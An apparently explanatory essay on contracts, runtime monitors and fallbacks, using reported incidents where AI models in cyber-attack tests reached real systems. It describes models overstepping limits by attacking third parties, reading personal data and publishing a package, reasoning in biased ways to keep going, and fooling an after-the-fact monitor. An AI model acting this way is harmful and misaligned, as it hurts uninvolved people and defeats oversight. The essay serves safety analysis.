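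An unreleased research model could not reach its target and broke into a company's application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better. It cautioned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. Each model had a different exercise and saw different evidence.

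A longer assessment on 9 September justified that caution. Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the recorded runs. The research model kept attacking in most of these reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues indicated that nobody had authorised the attack.

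In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It later also blamed recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It regretted having made strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating the incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR's 5 November report covers the speed of Anthropic's research and is separate from that investigation.

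### When a warning comes too late

Better evidence on timing comes from a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model attacked a real software project that it wrongly took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic later replayed the run from a point before the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 went ahead in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

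According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), an explicit warning about harm to real people reduced the 83 percent to 13 percent when it was inserted before the attack began. After the attack had begun, the model stopped by itself in 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic's explanation is that the model's progress notes convinced it that its approach was sound.

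AISI's results on warnings were less encouraging. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI repeatedly edited the summary of the model's progress to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, and the attack rate did not fall. The two teams may have edited the notes in different ways or at different points. Neither result supports relying on this model to abandon an attack after it has started, so the assumption has to be checked earlier, by something other than the model.

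### What a contract between the firms would have caught

Anthropic needed an environment with no route to the internet, and Irregular was in a position to guarantee one. If the firms had each written this down and compared the documents, they would probably have discovered the misunderstanding. Someone could still have configured the machines wrongly, just as the thruster program on Mars Climate Orbiter broke a clear specification. To catch that, someone also had to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, which takes seconds. Anthropic lists careful validation of every access path before the tests began among the measures that would have helped.

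The exercises also depended on the target being reachable. When the research model could not reach its target and Opus 4.7 struggled to, both looked elsewhere. Outside testers must now verify the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that each exercise can be solved, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Testers must also change the wording of their prompts. "You do not have internet access" describes the environment, so in a contract it is an assumption, and it does not specify what the model should do if there is a connection after all. The preferred wording in the new practices is "You should not access the internet", which works as a guarantee because it limits the model's own behaviour whether or not there is a connection. Prompts must also list the systems in scope, which none of the earlier ones did.

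A model can still ignore an instruction. If the isolation has failed and no monitor is running, only the model sees the evidence that its targets are real, and no agreement between the firms can make it respond well. Opus 4.7 had already concluded that the company was real, and it needed to check whether anyone had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 needed to read the evidence without favouring the interpretation that let it continue.

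Meyer's division of duties determines whether the caller or the routine is at fault. It is little help here because the organisations whose systems the models entered were neither, and had not agreed to any contract. Leaving behaviour undefined when the assumption is false is reasonable only if the two parties to the contract bear the consequences.

### Monitors that check assumptions

A runtime monitor can report a broken assumption separately from a broken guarantee, as ContrAgent does. After the incidents, Anthropic built a monitor that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

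Anthropic then tested its monitors on the incidents. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 run because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Those monitors then shared the model's false assumption. A monitor needs some evidence that the component did not produce, such as a network log showing a connection to an outside address. Catching the incidents that prompted the monitors is only weak evidence that they will catch the next one.

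False alarms are tolerable in this setting. If a monitor had wrongly stopped one run in 1,000, it would have interrupted about 141 of the 141,006 runs, and testers could have repeated them. False alarms are a bigger problem on a taxiway, where the monitor that Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed would eventually abort almost every long run.

### Somewhere safe to stop

A monitor also needs a safe state to put the system into. Engineers of automated vehicles call this a *minimal risk condition*, for example a car parked at the roadside with its lights flashing. The architecture proposed by Bensalem and colleagues has several steps before that. If the care robot's surroundings get worse, the operational layer can reduce the robot's autonomy, withdraw some of its tools, shorten the time it may act before a checkpoint, or hand control to a person. The layer may never give the robot more freedom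 in response to worse conditions.

Shutting down was the wrong fallback for Ariane 5's inertial units because the rocket could not fly without them. A language model in a test can usually stop without harming anyone, but only if the scaffold lets it. Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit eight times, but a misconfiguration prevented it. The model then looked for other ways to finish, broke into a third party's system and read someone's personal information. The run ended only when it reached its usage limit.

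Stopping also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. The package that Mythos 5 published stayed online for about an hour, until the repository's security system removed it. Halting the model just after the upload would have left the package there. An agent's fallback may therefore have to include withdrawing what it has published and telling the people affected.

### Guarantees that weaken by degrees

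A contract that assumes a temperature of at most 85 °C guarantees nothing above that limit, whether the sensor is one degree over or hundreds. Bensalem and colleagues want contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to the breach, which they call *robust contracts*. Suppose the speed sensor's error limit of 1 m/s grows by 0.2 m/s for every degree above 85 °C. At 95 °C, the error is then at most 3 m/s, and the designer of the cruise controller can plan for it.

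Such limits multiply along a chain. If each degree adds at most 0.2 m/s of sensor error, and each 1 m/s of sensor error takes the car at most 1.5 m/s further from the set speed, then each degree takes the car at most 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 m/s further from it.

Some assumptions hold completely or not at all. One open connection to the internet breaks a test environment's isolation as fully as a hundred would, since a model can reach the same systems through either. Bensalem and colleagues accept that some breaches, such as leaving the operational design domain, still need a monitor.

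The proposal still lacks the measure of distance it would need for language. "You do not have internet access" and "You do now have internet access" differ by one letter but mean opposite things, while two instructions with no words in common can mean the same thing. Existing methods can certify that a model tolerates a certain number of changed text fragments, but this does not establish that two plans are equivalent.

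Bensalem and colleagues see Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts, which treat breaches of soft rules as early signs of drift, as a first step. The share of soft rules that an agent breaks can be measured, but this measure weights every rule equally and can't detect a misunderstanding that breaks none of them.
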